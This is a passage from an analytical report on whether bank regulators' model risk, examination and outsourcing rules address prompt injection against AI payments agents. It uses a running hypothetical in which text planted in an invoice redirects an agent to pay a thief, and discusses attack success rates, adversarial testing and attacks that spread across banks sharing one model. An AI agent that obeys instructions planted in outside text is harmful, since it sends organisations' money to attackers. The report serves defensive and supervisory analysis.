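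When the agencies issued SR 26-2, they promised a formal request for information "in the near future". The OCC (2026) said the request would cover model risk management generally and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still called the request "planned" on 9 July. The agencies do not appear to have issued it since, so its questions are unknown.

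The announcement presents the subject as model risk, not security, so the agencies' questions might cover accuracy, explainability and validation but leave out what happens when an outsider writes to an agent. The agencies could ask banks whether they test agents with hostile text, how often the attacks succeed and which actions an agent can take without approval. The answers would also help fill the gap in banks' public disclosures.

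A request like the one planned imposes no rules and helps agencies gather views before they decide whether to act (The Daily Record, 2026). Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) may therefore be too confident in taking the plan as a sign that formal guidance is coming. The agencies made an earlier request in 2021, about models that detect money laundering, and the OCC withdrew it in April along with the rest of the old guidance.

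Regulators have been questioning banks privately. The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* cites unnamed sources who said regulators wanted to understand how banks use AI and were not yet being prescriptive. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that by October regulators were stepping up efforts to contain the risks. Private questioning may well change what a bank does, but it doesn't show other banks what a regulator considers adequate.

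### The dispute over the exclusion

The argument for leaving agents out of SR 26-2 is that the old framework fitted them badly and slowed useful tools. Banks had complained about the fit before the change, including in a 2025 letter from the Consumer Bankers Association. The payments agent example supports part of this argument, since a bank could have spent months comparing the agent's payments with last year's invoices and still missed the risk of prompt injection.

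The American Banker opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* also defends the exclusion, arguing that no fixed framework could keep pace with the technology. It adds that banks' existing duties still apply and that the footnote is "not a reprieve". The argument about pace is a fair objection to detailed rules about particular models. It is a weaker objection to a general expectation that banks test any agent that reads outside text and can send money, because that expectation would not go out of date with the next model.

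Critics object that the agencies removed the old framework for agents without replacing it. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, complains that bankers have to sort out agentic AI for themselves. In September, state attorneys general took their concerns about AI and the financial system to Congress. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, says they wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance.

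The lack of rules may not speed up deployment either. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, wrote to the Treasury Secretary in June that unclear regulation of AI agents holds back innovation and puts banks and their customers at risk, and he asked the Treasury to bring interested groups together to work out a clearer approach (Warner, 2026). Part of the industry agrees. The American Fintech Council's *AFC Letter in Support of AI Agent Act* (2026) calls a clear and durable federal framework essential and backs Warner's draft bill. The bill's full name refers to access, gatekeepers and nondiscriminatory transfer, which suggests it is more about whether customers' agents can access accounts than about how banks test their own agents.

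Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, takes a position between the two sides. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026), he accepts that federal guidance stopped short of rules for AI but argues that examiners already have tools they can use. Michelle Bowman, who leads supervision at the Federal Reserve, puts more of the responsibility on banks. According to *Bowman* (Campbell, 2026), she wants boards and managers to take an active part in preventing cyber incidents, with oversight that suits each bank's size and complexity.

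No federal model risk guidance has replaced SR 11-7 for agents, but state regulators, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have started to produce material for their examiners. In September, their umbrella group published questions and risk tiers for inspecting AI, as Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

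## What do bank examiners look at when a bank uses agents?

OCC examiners have a new guide to banks' use of AI. The hypothetical bank doesn't have to follow the guide, but its payments agent would probably count as one of the riskier uses under it. State examiners received their own material on AI in September 2026, and Reuters had reported in June that federal examiners were already raising AI in every routine examination.

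### The OCC's framework

The OCC's guide *Super Intelligence* (2026) is a supervisory framework for evaluating banks' use of "super intelligence" (SI) in ordinary business, including payments. The agency issued it on 4 November 2026 as Bulletin 2026-54.

AI researchers usually reserve that term for systems that far outperform people. The OCC applies it to everything that federal law has called artificial intelligence, plus the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". It cites an executive order published on 2 October for the new name. The OCC's examples of SI include even a simple agent that follows fixed rules. The OCC also used SI to help prepare the framework, which a person then edited and approved.

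The OCC explains in a footnote that the framework is more relevant to generative and agentic SI, which SR 26-2 leaves out. For a national bank's payments agent, the framework is the closest thing to a federal successor to SR 11-7, although the OCC wrote it for examiners, not banks.

The OCC groups the framework's sixteen components under six pillars. Human oversight and cybersecurity each appear under two pillars. The questions in the last column are illustrations for the payments agent and don't come from the OCC.

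| Pillar | Components | A question for the payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | May it pay an account that isn't in the bank's records? |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | How much could it send to a thief before anyone noticed? |
| Control | Human oversight, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity | What stops it from obeying an instruction in an invoice? |
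| Oversight | Governance and accountability, human oversight, performance monitoring, reporting and transparency | Who answers for the agent, and who watches its payments? |
| Resilience | Operational resilience, cybersecurity | Can staff switch it off and still pay suppliers? |
| Assurance | Testing, documentation and auditability, third-party and vendor risk, internal audit and independent challenge | What evidence shows that the controls work? |

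The OCC's wording fits a redirected agent better than SR 11-7's did. Under SR 11-7, a bank could argue that the agent had made no error and that nobody at the bank had misused it. The OCC's risk pillar covers the consequences of an agent's action being "not fit for purpose", such as a payment to a thief, whatever the cause. The control pillar covers "inappropriate" actions as well as unauthorised ones, which helps because the bank's payment system would treat the redirected payment as authorised.

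How precisely a bank describes its agent can determine whether a redirected payment counts as a breach. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, a bank may document what an agent is and isn't designed to do, who or what may invoke it, which data and systems it may use, and when a person should review or suspend it. If a bank writes that its agent "pays supplier invoices up to $10,000", the agent stays within its permitted use even when outside text redirects such a payment to a new account. The payment would be a clear breach if the bank had written that the agent pays only accounts already on file.

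The OCC tells examiners not to treat SI as a separate risk category, because it mostly adds to or changes risks that banks already manage. The OCC also doesn't require banks to set a separate SI risk appetite, meaning the amount of such risk they are willing to take. There is a good case for this, since money lost through a redirected agent is still lost to fraud, which banks have long employed people to prevent.

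The drawback is that the model team and the security team may each leave prompt injection to the other, which could also have happened under SR 11-7. The framework's governance component may help, since it suggests a complete inventory of SI uses and a named owner for each. The owner of the payments agent could at least ask both teams who had tested it with hostile text.

### Where the payments agent would rank

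The framework's central principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse increase. A bank may therefore classify an agent by those consequences, by how much decision-making the bank has handed over to it, and by how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less; in the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent authorized to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafting.

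Morrison Foerster lists nine factors a bank could consider. The table applies them to the payments agent and to a drafting assistant that runs on the same language model.

| Factor | Payments agent | Internal drafting assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence of a decision | Money leaves the bank | An employee gets a bad draft |
| Reversibility | Poor once a thief has moved the money | The employee deletes the draft |
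| Customer and financial impact | Up to $10,000 a payment, with no limit on the total | Small unless someone relies on the draft |
| Autonomy | Pays without approval | Waits for an employee |
| Data sensitivity | Suppliers' accounts, possibly customers' too | Depends on the documents |
| Explainability | Low | Low |
| Provenance | An outside company's model | The same model |
| Scope of permissions | Reads email, looks up accounts, sends money | Writes text |
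| Interdependencies | Email, account records, payment system | Few |

The two systems score the same on explainability and provenance, the factors most closely tied to the model itself. Most of the difference between them comes from what the bank lets the model do.

The OCC also gives examiners an illustrative method for sorting SI systems into risk tiers. The payments agent would probably fall into one of the upper tiers because it moves money without approval and its payments are hard to recover. The $10,000 limit and the absence of any direct harm to consumers are reasons not to put it in the top tier, but those reasons would weaken if the bank raised the limit or let the agent look up customers' accounts.

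The total an agent has authority to send is a better basis for ranking it than the size of one payment, though a bank could still argue for a low ranking because a single $10,000 payment is trivial to it. If the agent handles 5,000 invoices a month, it could in principle send $50 million a month without anyone's approval. Morrison Foerster lists operating volume as a factor that may determine how much human involvement an agent needs, so an examiner would have some basis for looking at the total.

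The framework distinguishes a "human in the loop", who approves an action before it happens, from a "human on the loop", who monitors the agent and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The payments agent has nobody in the loop for payments below its limit. An employee who reads a list of completed payments each evening isn't really on the loop either, because the money has already gone.

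None of the nine factors directly concerns who can write the text that an agent reads. Suppose one agent pays only the orders that staff enter, while another has the same tools but also opens suppliers' emails. The two might rank equally on consequences, though an outsider could redirect the email-reading agent much more easily. A bank could account for this difference by extending "provenance" to the agent's inputs, but it would have to think of that itself.

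A ranking by consequence stays current longer than a ranking by likelihood. Attack success rates change whenever a new model is released or attackers improve, but what an attacker could do with the agent's tools changes only when the bank changes the tools. David C's advice to imagine handing those tools to the attacker follows the same logic.

### Would an examiner ask about hostile text?

Neither the OCC's executive summary of the framework nor Morrison Foerster's account of the cybersecurity component mentions prompt injection or adversarial testing. The account lists access management, data and model integrity, secure development, monitoring, incident response and recovery. An examiner could go through that list with the hypothetical bank, find every login and server well protected, and never learn that an invoice can redirect the agent.

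The component comes closest to addressing the problem when it treats an agent's permissions and tools as part of the "attack surface", the set of points at which an attacker could get at a system. This idea is useful, and an examiner who applied it would ask why an agent that reads strangers' emails can also send money. But the emails are part of the attack surface too, and a bank that counted only permissions would miss the text an attacker could use to redirect the agent.

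Performance monitoring could also reveal the problem. The OCC suggests that monitoring may cover rare events that could cause material harm, as well as average performance. A bank that tracks only the share of invoices its agent pays correctly could report 99.9% accuracy in a month when an attacker redirected five payments out of 5,000.

Morrison Foerster reports that the appropriate range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how material the use is. A bank that had ranked its payments agent low could therefore justify light testing. The OCC devotes only about a page to the subject, which leaves room to recommend adversarial tests but little to help an examiner tell a good test from a poor one. That difference matters because results can depend heavily on the quality of the attacker, as Anthropic's results for Opus 5 showed.

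Other bodies address prompt injection by name. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, explains the terms in *Understanding Generative AI and Prompt Injection Fundamentals* and discusses what firms of different sizes should consider. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025), a research centre at the London School of Economics, describes malicious instructions embedded in documents that an AI system reads, and says that identifying such weaknesses requires red-teaming. By that standard, an examiner would have to ask for the results of a test attack as well as review the bank's paperwork.

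Nothing prevents an examiner from doing this. A short set of questions would cover most of the ground:

- Which text from outside the bank reaches the agent?
- Who has tried to redirect it, and were they independent of the team that built it?
- How many different attacks did they try, and how many worked?
- Has the bank repeated the test since the model last changed?

The American Banker opinion piece that criticised the gap in SR 26-2 predicted that examiners would ask, on general safety and soundness grounds, how a bank tests and monitors its agents and who provides effective challenge.

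### A guide that banks need not follow

The framework sets no supervisory expectations or enforceable standards for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), which draws on two OCC releases, reports that the agency doesn't expect banks to use the framework to assess their own super intelligence. Examiners are to tailor their work to the importance of each use and to the bank's size and complexity.

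The OCC's wording is consistent with this. It says controls "could" increase with the consequences, and riskier uses "may" warrant more independent validation. The OCC is firmer in the executive summary, where it says that risks in general, including SI's contribution to them, "should be identified, measured, monitored and controlled". But the standard there is the bank's own risk management framework, so a bank whose framework omits prompt injection could comply without ever testing for it.

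The OCC has reasons for being tentative. It calls SI and agentic SI novel and fast-changing, and plans to update the framework regularly, partly in response to feedback. Detailed requirements might also push a small community bank into testing a meeting summariser as thoroughly as a payments agent. Because the framework is flexible, though, two examiners could reasonably reach different views of the same agent.

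Banks may well follow the framework even though it isn't binding. Morrison Foerster points out that it gives them insight into what examiners may consider, and banks have an obvious reason to prepare answers to likely questions. Banks also followed SR 11-7, which wasn't binding either. The American Banker piece notes that GAO had classed SR 11-7 as a rule under the Congressional Review Act, and concludes that it carried "full supervisory expectation" whatever its label. That conclusion goes too far, because the Act requires agencies to send even some non-binding guidance to Congress. The claim is more plausible if it means only that banks felt they had to comply.

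The OCC has tried harder this time to prevent that. It addressed the new framework to examiners, rather than to banks as it did with SR 11-7, and says it does not expect banks to use it. How much this statement affects banks will depend on how individual examiners behave.

### What state examiners may ask

If the hypothetical bank has a state charter, its state examiners will have different material, released on 16 September by the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), which represents state regulators. According to Targeted News Service, which carried the announcement, the material is meant to help examiners assess AI at state-chartered banks and other state-licensed financial companies. Pape reported that it includes questions, document requests and risk tiers.

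State regulators' examination material covers generative AI, which federal model risk guidance still excludes, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026). By mid-November, state regulators were making AI part of routine supervision, according to PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026). They were also giving banks more concrete expectations for documenting how they use AI, manage its risks and protect consumers.

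Examiners may first ask where the bank uses AI. PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* (2026) warns that even a bank that answers "nowhere" could have to produce its software and vendor inventories, its list of approved tools and its records of recent platform changes. The bank might not know that a vendor's latest update included AI, or that some staff rely on unapproved tools.

It makes sense to start here because nobody can test an agent that the bank doesn't know it has. The question could be hard to answer for a bank like Customers Bank, whose employees build many of their own agents. The records of platform changes are particularly useful for agents. An examiner could learn from them that a supplier had replaced the language model since the bank's last test, or that an update had let an old invoice program act on what it reads.

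None of these requests concerns manipulation. The hypothetical bank could give the examiner a perfect inventory that lists its payments agent, the agent's supplier and the date of the last update, and the examiner would still not know whether a stranger's invoice can redirect the agent. The examiner could use the inventory to decide which system to ask about next.

New York has gone further on general cybersecurity. Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks* reports that a senior state regulator urged banks and insurers to keep up with new threats, and gave the launch of powerful AI models as an example of a development that can require an updated risk assessment. The warning covered threats to banks in general, but a bank could apply the same reasoning to its own agent, because a stronger model can help attackers find wording that redirects the agent even if the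 agent hasn't changed.

### What federal examiners asked during 2026

Hacking was the urgent subject early in 2026. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos, a model that can quickly find weaknesses in software, because criminals might use it for cyber attacks. Claims Journal's *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (2026) reported in May that regulators had delayed some cybersecurity examinations at big banks to give the banks time to understand the model. The OCC was running its own trial of Mythos. People familiar with the matter said examiners were still in contact with the banks and that the delay didn't mean less oversight.

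Examiners who understand computer security are best placed to recognise prompt injection. If they spend the year on AI-assisted break-ins, they will have less time to examine a bank's own agents.

On 12 June, Reuters reported that regulators had begun asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Reuters also reported, according to Tolomia (2026), that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had made AI a standing topic in every examination, and that examiners raised it in writing and in person, mainly to gather facts.

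Several outlets carried this news, but they all relied on Reuters, whose sources were three unnamed people, so the reports count as one piece of evidence. The OCC's decision five months later to issue a framework for examiners makes the news more believable.

The questions focused on higher-risk functions, such as lending, verifying customers' identities and checking customers against sanctions lists. Sexton (2026), in *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting*, adds that lawyers expected mortgage brokers to face similar questions. Specific laws govern all three functions, so an examiner who finds a fault may be able to cite a violation. No comparable law governs how a bank pays its own suppliers, so the payments agent might get less attention than a lending agent, even though it can lose money faster.

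Questions about these functions could still lead an examiner to prompt injection. An agent that verifies identities reads documents supplied by the applicant, and a dishonest applicant can put instructions in them. An examiner could ask what happens in that case, and then ask the same about every other agent at the bank.

The Federal Reserve has described its approach in broader terms. Michelle Bowman, its head of supervision, said that it would keep considering how to supervise new capabilities such as those of Mythos effectively, and that it needed to determine whether its existing framework was appropriate (PYMNTS's *Fed Prepares New Playbook to Support Bank AI Adoption*). In July, Campbell reported Bowman's view that low-risk uses of AI should be regulated more lightly. This fits the OCC's ranking by consequence, provided someone checks the ranking. A bank might well describe its payments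 agent as routine back-office automation, and an examiner who accepted that description would not examine the agent further.

### Are the examiners' existing tools enough?

Patrick Harker, the former president of the Philadelphia Fed, would probably see these developments as support for his view that examiners already have a good template for regulating AI. He made that argument on 25 September, almost six weeks before the OCC's framework came out.

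Harker's argument is convincing about finding problems. An examiner can demand documents, interview staff and see test results that no bank publishes. An examiner can also ask whether the hypothetical bank has ever tested its agent with a hostile invoice, which an investor has no way to find out. The OCC's framework makes examiners more likely to ask, since it directs attention to agents that can act without approval.

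It is less convincing about making a bank fix what the examiner finds. Suppose the hypothetical bank admits it has never tested its agent and has no plans to. It can correctly add that the OCC doesn't expect it to use the framework. Under the limits on criticism that took effect two days before the framework came out, the examiner could understand the weakness and still lack grounds to insist on a fix.

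Many banks would probably act without being forced, because a bank loses its own money when its agent pays a thief, and testing the agent with some hostile invoices costs little by comparison. Harker's approach should work reasonably well with a bank that hadn't thought of prompt injection, but less well with one that had considered the risk and accepted it.

Timing is also a difficulty because smaller US banks generally have a full examination only every 12 to 18 months, though the largest have examiners working with them all year. A supplier could replace the model behind a payments agent several times between visits, so a test the examiner saw in January may reveal little about the agent in use by December.

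Over several years, examiners' questions could also help solve the enforcement problem, which exists partly because there is no generally accepted standard yet for testing agents. Examiners who see the practices of dozens of banks would learn what careful banks do. If most banks began testing any agent that reads outside text and can send money, an examiner could more easily argue that a bank without such tests was imprudent, but would still have to show that the harm could be material.

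## Do outsourcing rules reach the risk in a supplier's model?

Outsourcing rules cover the hypothetical bank's payments agent more clearly than model risk guidance does, because they apply to a bank's dealings with suppliers, whatever they sell. They also matter more than they did a year ago, because SR 26-2 has taken agents out of the model risk guidance. Banks had mostly managed AI through model risk management and third-party risk management, according to the Consumer Bankers Association's *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking*. But regulators wrote the outsourcing rules mainly for suppliers that go bankrupt, leak data or stop working, and text in an invoice can redirect a supplier's agent when none of these has happened.

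### How a bank controls a supplier

Suppose a software vendor built the payments agent and rents the language model from the model's maker through a cloud host. The bank has a contract only with the vendor. The 2023 guidance from the Federal Reserve and the other two US banking agencies divides such a relationship into the stages of planning, due diligence, contract negotiation, monitoring and termination.

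Due diligence is the investigation a bank makes before it signs a contract with a vendor. The agencies suggest checking, among other things, the vendor's information security and its reliance on subcontractors. Their list doesn't include asking whether anyone has tried to redirect the agent with a hostile invoice, though a bank could easily ask this when it checks security. A bank that kept to the list could learn a lot about the vendor without learning much about how its agent behaves.

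The contract typically covers the standard of service, notice of incidents, who bears which losses, and whether the vendor may subcontract. Service standards usually measure availability and speed, and a redirected agent can still meet both. A bank could also require a maximum attack success rate on an agreed set of tests. The guidance does not prevent this, but a vendor would probably resist promising a rate that depends on another company's model and on attackers who keep improving.

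The agencies also suggest a right to audit the supplier and make it fix any problems found. Auditors ordinarily inspect records, premises and controls, but these would not show which invoices redirect the agent. Finding that out requires attacking the agent, and a supplier's terms of use may forbid attempts to get round its safeguards. The audit right is therefore much more useful if it includes permission to run such attacks.

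After signing, the bank monitors the vendor, more closely if the relationship is riskier, and plans how it would end the contract. It might switch to another vendor or go back to having staff pay the invoices. Switching vendors helps less with prompt injection than with most supplier problems, because outside text can redirect other vendors' agents too.

In the EU, DORA makes most of these steps legal requirements. Every contract for a technology service must describe the service, state where the supplier will process data, set service levels and give the bank rights to terminate. If the service supports a critical or important function, the supplier must also accept unrestricted inspection and audit, help with the transition when the bank leaves, and report developments that could materially affect its ability to deliver. This reporting duty concerns whether the supplier can still provide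 the agreed service, so it might not cover a new model that is just as fast but more likely to follow instructions in outside text.

UK rules have a similar structure. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of UK banks, expects audit rights, control over subcontracting and an exit plan for any material outsourcing. Banks must notify it of such arrangements in advance. It also expects them to manage material risks from suppliers whose services aren't outsourcing. A bank therefore gains little by classing a rented model as a software purchase rather than outsourcing.

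The stricter EU and UK outsourcing terms apply only if the service is important enough. They would almost certainly cover an agent that carries out customers' payments, but might not cover one that pays the bank's own suppliers.

### What the 2026 proposal would change

The US guidance may soon become much shorter. On 11 September 2026, the three banking agencies and the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) proposed a replacement. Comments were due on 16 November, but the agencies extended the deadline to 16 December, as Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reported. The Federal Reserve gave the same extra month for comments on its separate proposed guide for the traditional community banks it supervises. The 2023 guidance stays in place until the agencies adopt a final replacement.

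The first three columns of the table follow Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The last column applies the changes to the payments agent.

| Subject | 2023 guidance | 2026 proposal | Likely effect for the payments agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships that need most attention | Those that support critical activities | Those whose disruption could cause a non-trivial breach of law or, with material likelihood, material financial harm | The vendor probably falls outside the group |
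| Inventory of suppliers | Complete | Possibly useful, but low-risk relationships can be left out | The bank might not list the vendor |
| Contracts and monitoring | Lists of factors to consider | No such lists | The bank has less to cite when it asks for test results |
| The bank's own risk assessment | No stated deference | Examiners consider the bank's "reasonable judgment" | An examiner would find a low rating harder to dispute |
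| Help from others | Not emphasised | Consortia, standards bodies, auditors and consultants | Banks could share the cost of testing a model |

Morrison Foerster's comparison lists no provision on AI. A client alert could omit a passing reference, but it would probably mention special terms for AI suppliers or an exclusion like the one in SR 26-2. If the proposal contains neither, it would apply to the agent's vendor on the same terms as to any other supplier.

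The change that matters most for prompt injection is the new definition of a higher-risk relationship, which depends on what would happen if the relationship were disrupted. When text in an invoice redirects the agent, the vendor's service continues as normal, so a bank that fully understood prompt injection could still conclude that the relationship isn't higher-risk. Under the 2023 guidance, by contrast, an activity can be critical if a supplier's failure would expose the bank to significant risk, and "failure" can cover a product that behaves badly as well as one that stops working.

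A bank could also leave the vendor of an invoice-paying agent off its inventory of third-party relationships. The agencies give administrative and clerical tasks as examples of relationships a bank may decide not to list, and paying invoices is clerical work. The examples apply only if the relationship poses limited risk, and an agent with the power to send money arguably does not meet that condition. But someone at the bank has to recognize this before the vendor is left off.

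There is a reasonable case for a shorter text. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management Observations and Recommendations for Federal Banking Agencies* (2026), written with three other trade groups, draws on a roundtable of banks, suppliers, and current and former regulators. Participants complained that some examiners treat the 2023 guidance as a checklist. A bank can spend months collecting a vendor's documents without testing whether the vendor's agent will follow malicious instructions in an invoice, so requiring fewer documents might leave more time for useful tests. The proposal also puts identifying risks first, which suits prompt injection if the bank already knows about it.

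The same participants still wanted to keep the detail in the guidance, because banks cite it in negotiations when a supplier is reluctant to share information about its security or how it handles incidents. One participant gave the exclusion of agents from SR 26-2 as an example of a change that could damage third-party risk management. Trade groups for banks usually ask for less guidance, so their request to keep this detail is more persuasive. Four months later, the agencies proposed removing many of the lists.

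### The parties behind one redirected payment

Outsourcing rules give the bank varying control over the companies that helped supply the agent, and almost none over the person who wrote the invoice.

| Party | The bank's link to it | What it controls | What the rules give the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software vendor | Direct contract | The agent's instructions, tools and checks | Due diligence, contract terms, audit and exit |
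| Model's maker | Usually through the vendor or cloud host | How readily the model obeys outside text | Answers that the vendor obtains, plus published test results |
| Cloud host | Usually through the vendor | Servers, access and sometimes filters | Security reports and the vendor's own oversight |
| Author of the malicious invoice | None, or a contract for other goods | The text that the agent reads | Very little |

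The model's maker knows most about the weakness, but the bank has no contract with the maker. The trade groups want regulators to confirm that a bank need only judge how well its direct supplier oversees subcontractors and check that the bank's requirements pass down the chain. That is realistic, since a bank can face legal obstacles even to asking to see a contract between two other companies. But for the payments agent, it means relying on the vendor to ask the maker how often injected instructions work, and under what conditions. According to the Consumer Bankers Association, many smaller technology vendors don't know the supervisory rules behind their bank customers' questions. Some may also know no more about prompt injection than the bank does.

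EU rules reach further down the supply chain. For a critical or important function, the supplier has to warn the bank of material changes in subcontracting, and the bank can object. The bank would have a good claim to advance notice if the supplier switched from one maker's model to another's, but it might get no notice of a move to the same maker's next model, because the subcontractor would be unchanged.

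Outsourcing rules suit the cloud host better than any other party, because its typical failures are outages and break-ins, which banks have long experience of managing through contracts and audits. But even a perfectly secure host would deliver the malicious invoice to the model.

The invoice could come from a criminal with no connection to the bank, in which case the bank has no contract or due diligence file to consult. The criminal could also have taken over a real supplier's mailbox. That supplier has a contract with the bank, perhaps for cleaning its offices, and the bank could in principle check the supplier's email security. Few banks would do that for a cleaning company, and under the 2026 proposal the bank might not even keep the company in the inventory. A dishonest supplier that wrote the injection itself would be easier to pursue, because the bank could sue it and stop buying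 from it.

Whether an outsider can redirect the agent depends partly on who can send it text. An inventory of the agent's suppliers leaves out most of these people, so even a bank with a flawless inventory would need a separate list of who can send text to its agent.

### What a bank can learn from the model's maker

A bank that asks a model's maker about security often receives an independent auditor's report on the company's controls, such as who can get into its systems. The report is good evidence about the risk of stolen data, but not about whether an invoice can redirect the model. The attack success rates that Anthropic and OpenAI publish are more relevant. The bank would also want results for agents that have tools like its own and the safeguards it is buying, tested against an attacker who adapts and tries many times. It would need to know whether a different model sometimes answers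 its requests, as happens with Fable 5.1.

Whether the bank gets these answers depends on its bargaining power. Participants in the roundtable reported that banks often can't get the information, audit rights or contractual protections they want from dominant suppliers, particularly in cloud computing and AI infrastructure. Anthropic took part, as did JPMorganChase and several other banks, but the roundtable's rules bar anyone from attributing the complaints to a particular company.

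The trade groups therefore ask regulators not to criticise a bank for failing to get information that isn't commercially available. This is fair for a maker's unpublished tests, which a community bank has no way to get. It is a weaker excuse for a bank that knows nothing about its own agent, because the bank can test the agent without the maker's help.

Certification could help with the work that is the same for every bank. The FDIC wants to create an independent body to help certify whether banks' suppliers meet federal guidelines on third-party risk, according to Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026). It is working on the plan with trade groups for banks and financial technology companies. Mittal (2026), in *The FDIC's fintech certifications end where partnership risks begin*, calls the plan valuable but objects that it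 can't account for risks specific to two companies working together.

Prompt injection supports that objection. The same model might summarise meetings at one bank and send money at another, but a certificate for the model would be the same at both. Even an attack's chance of success can depend on the setup, as Fable 5.1's results showed. The 2026 proposal would encourage banks to form consortia, and a consortium could sensibly pay for one thorough test attack on a widely used model, though each member would still have to test its own agent.

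Any such evidence goes out of date when the maker updates the model. Makers commonly let business customers stay on a date-stamped version for a time, then retire it. The model in that version stays fixed, but the maker may still change the filters around it. Refusing every update would leave the bank with a model that is usually easier to redirect than newer ones. The bank needs notice of changes to the model and its safeguards, and enough time to repeat its tests before the changes reach the live agent.

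None of the US guidance requires these terms. The OCC's framework for examiners comes closest. Morrison Foerster reports that under it a bank may reassess an agent after a material change and adapt its checks to "continuously updated models". The roundtable's participants also thought that one-off checks were becoming less effective and favoured continuous monitoring. Monitoring the payments agent would have to include sending it hostile invoices at regular intervals, because a dashboard of the vendor's uptime and credit rating would not show that an update had made the model easier to redirect.

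### Regulators' powers over the suppliers

Regulators can sometimes examine a supplier directly, so they don't have to rely on the bank's weak bargaining position. In the US, the Bank Service Company Act lets the banking agencies examine certain services that another company performs for a bank as if the bank performed them itself. The Act covers bookkeeping, accounting and similar work, so the agencies could probably examine the vendor of an agent that pays invoices. They would find it harder to examine the model's maker, which answers requests from the vendor's software and may not know that a bank is involved.

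The Act lets the agencies examine suppliers but doesn't require them to test a model, and their findings are mostly confidential. The Consumer Bankers Association's report lists the Act among longer-term ways to hold vendors accountable, and the confidentiality of supervisory information among the remaining difficulties. The NCUA can't examine credit unions' suppliers in the same way, because its power to do so expired in 2001.

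US regulators have recently focused on a different kind of supplier, the core providers that run the central record of a bank's accounts. Many small banks depend on one of a handful of these companies. The OCC's *Bank Activities* (2025) asked community banks about their difficulties with core providers and other essential suppliers. When the agencies proposed the new guidance in September, they also issued a statement on core providers. The agencies think these companies sometimes give banks too little transparency, according to American Banker's *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (2026). A bank that can't get clear answers from its core provider is unlikely to do better with a large AI developer.

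DORA gave the EU a stronger system. The European supervisory authorities designate technology suppliers as critical if a large-scale failure would have a systemic effect on the financial sector. A lead overseer can then demand information, carry out inspections and issue recommendations. A supplier that withholds information or refuses an inspection can face daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. A supplier that only rejects a recommendation doesn't face such penalties, but as a last resort national authorities can make banks suspend or stop using its service.

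The first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, had 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. An overseer can therefore inspect the cloud hosts through which many banks use language models. Google and Microsoft also develop their own models, so oversight at least partly covers some model makers. But the criteria for designation concern dependence and disruption, and an overseer could examine data centres and recovery plans without checking how often a hosted model follows instructions planted in outside text.

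Other EU work has the same emphasis. In October, the EU's main banking regulator issued guidelines for large banks on outages at important IT providers and on suppliers that can't continue critical services (Hodge, 2026, *EU banking regulator issues new TPRM guidelines for large banks, FS firms*). A separate question is whether a redirected agent counts as a disruption under DORA's rules on testing and incident reporting.

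The UK's regime for critical third parties began in January 2025. The Treasury can designate a supplier if disruption to its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. Regulators can then set rules for the supplier and investigate it. One rule requires the supplier to manage changes systematically, which could apply when a model's maker replaces the model behind thousands of agents. The rule binds only designated suppliers, and a year after the regime began, the Treasury had designated none. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the government to designate the AI and cloud providers on which the financial sector depends.

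### When many banks share one model

Banks that rent the same model share its weaknesses. Suppose that 100 banks use the same payments agent, and that each malicious invoice has a 0.5% chance of success. An attacker sends two malicious invoices to each bank, or 200 in all. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 63%, the same as for 200 invoices sent to one bank. But each bank receives only two of them, so none has much reason to suspect an attack.

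Once an invoice works at one bank, the attacker can send it to the other 99. If it works at all of them, those banks lose up to $990,000 in total, but none loses more than $10,000. Each could correctly decide that its loss was immaterial and that its relationship with the vendor was not higher-risk. The US tests of materiality apply to one bank at a time, so they would miss a loss spread across many.

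This example exaggerates how easily an attack would spread. The banks might give their agents different instructions, and wording that works on one may fail on another. But using different models offers only partial protection, since Gray Swan built its benchmark from attacks that had transferred well between models.

Sharing a model also has advantages. When the maker fixes a weakness, every bank using the model benefits at once. The maker might notice the same strange invoice arriving at many banks, a pattern no single bank could see, but promises to keep business customers' data private may limit what it can inspect.

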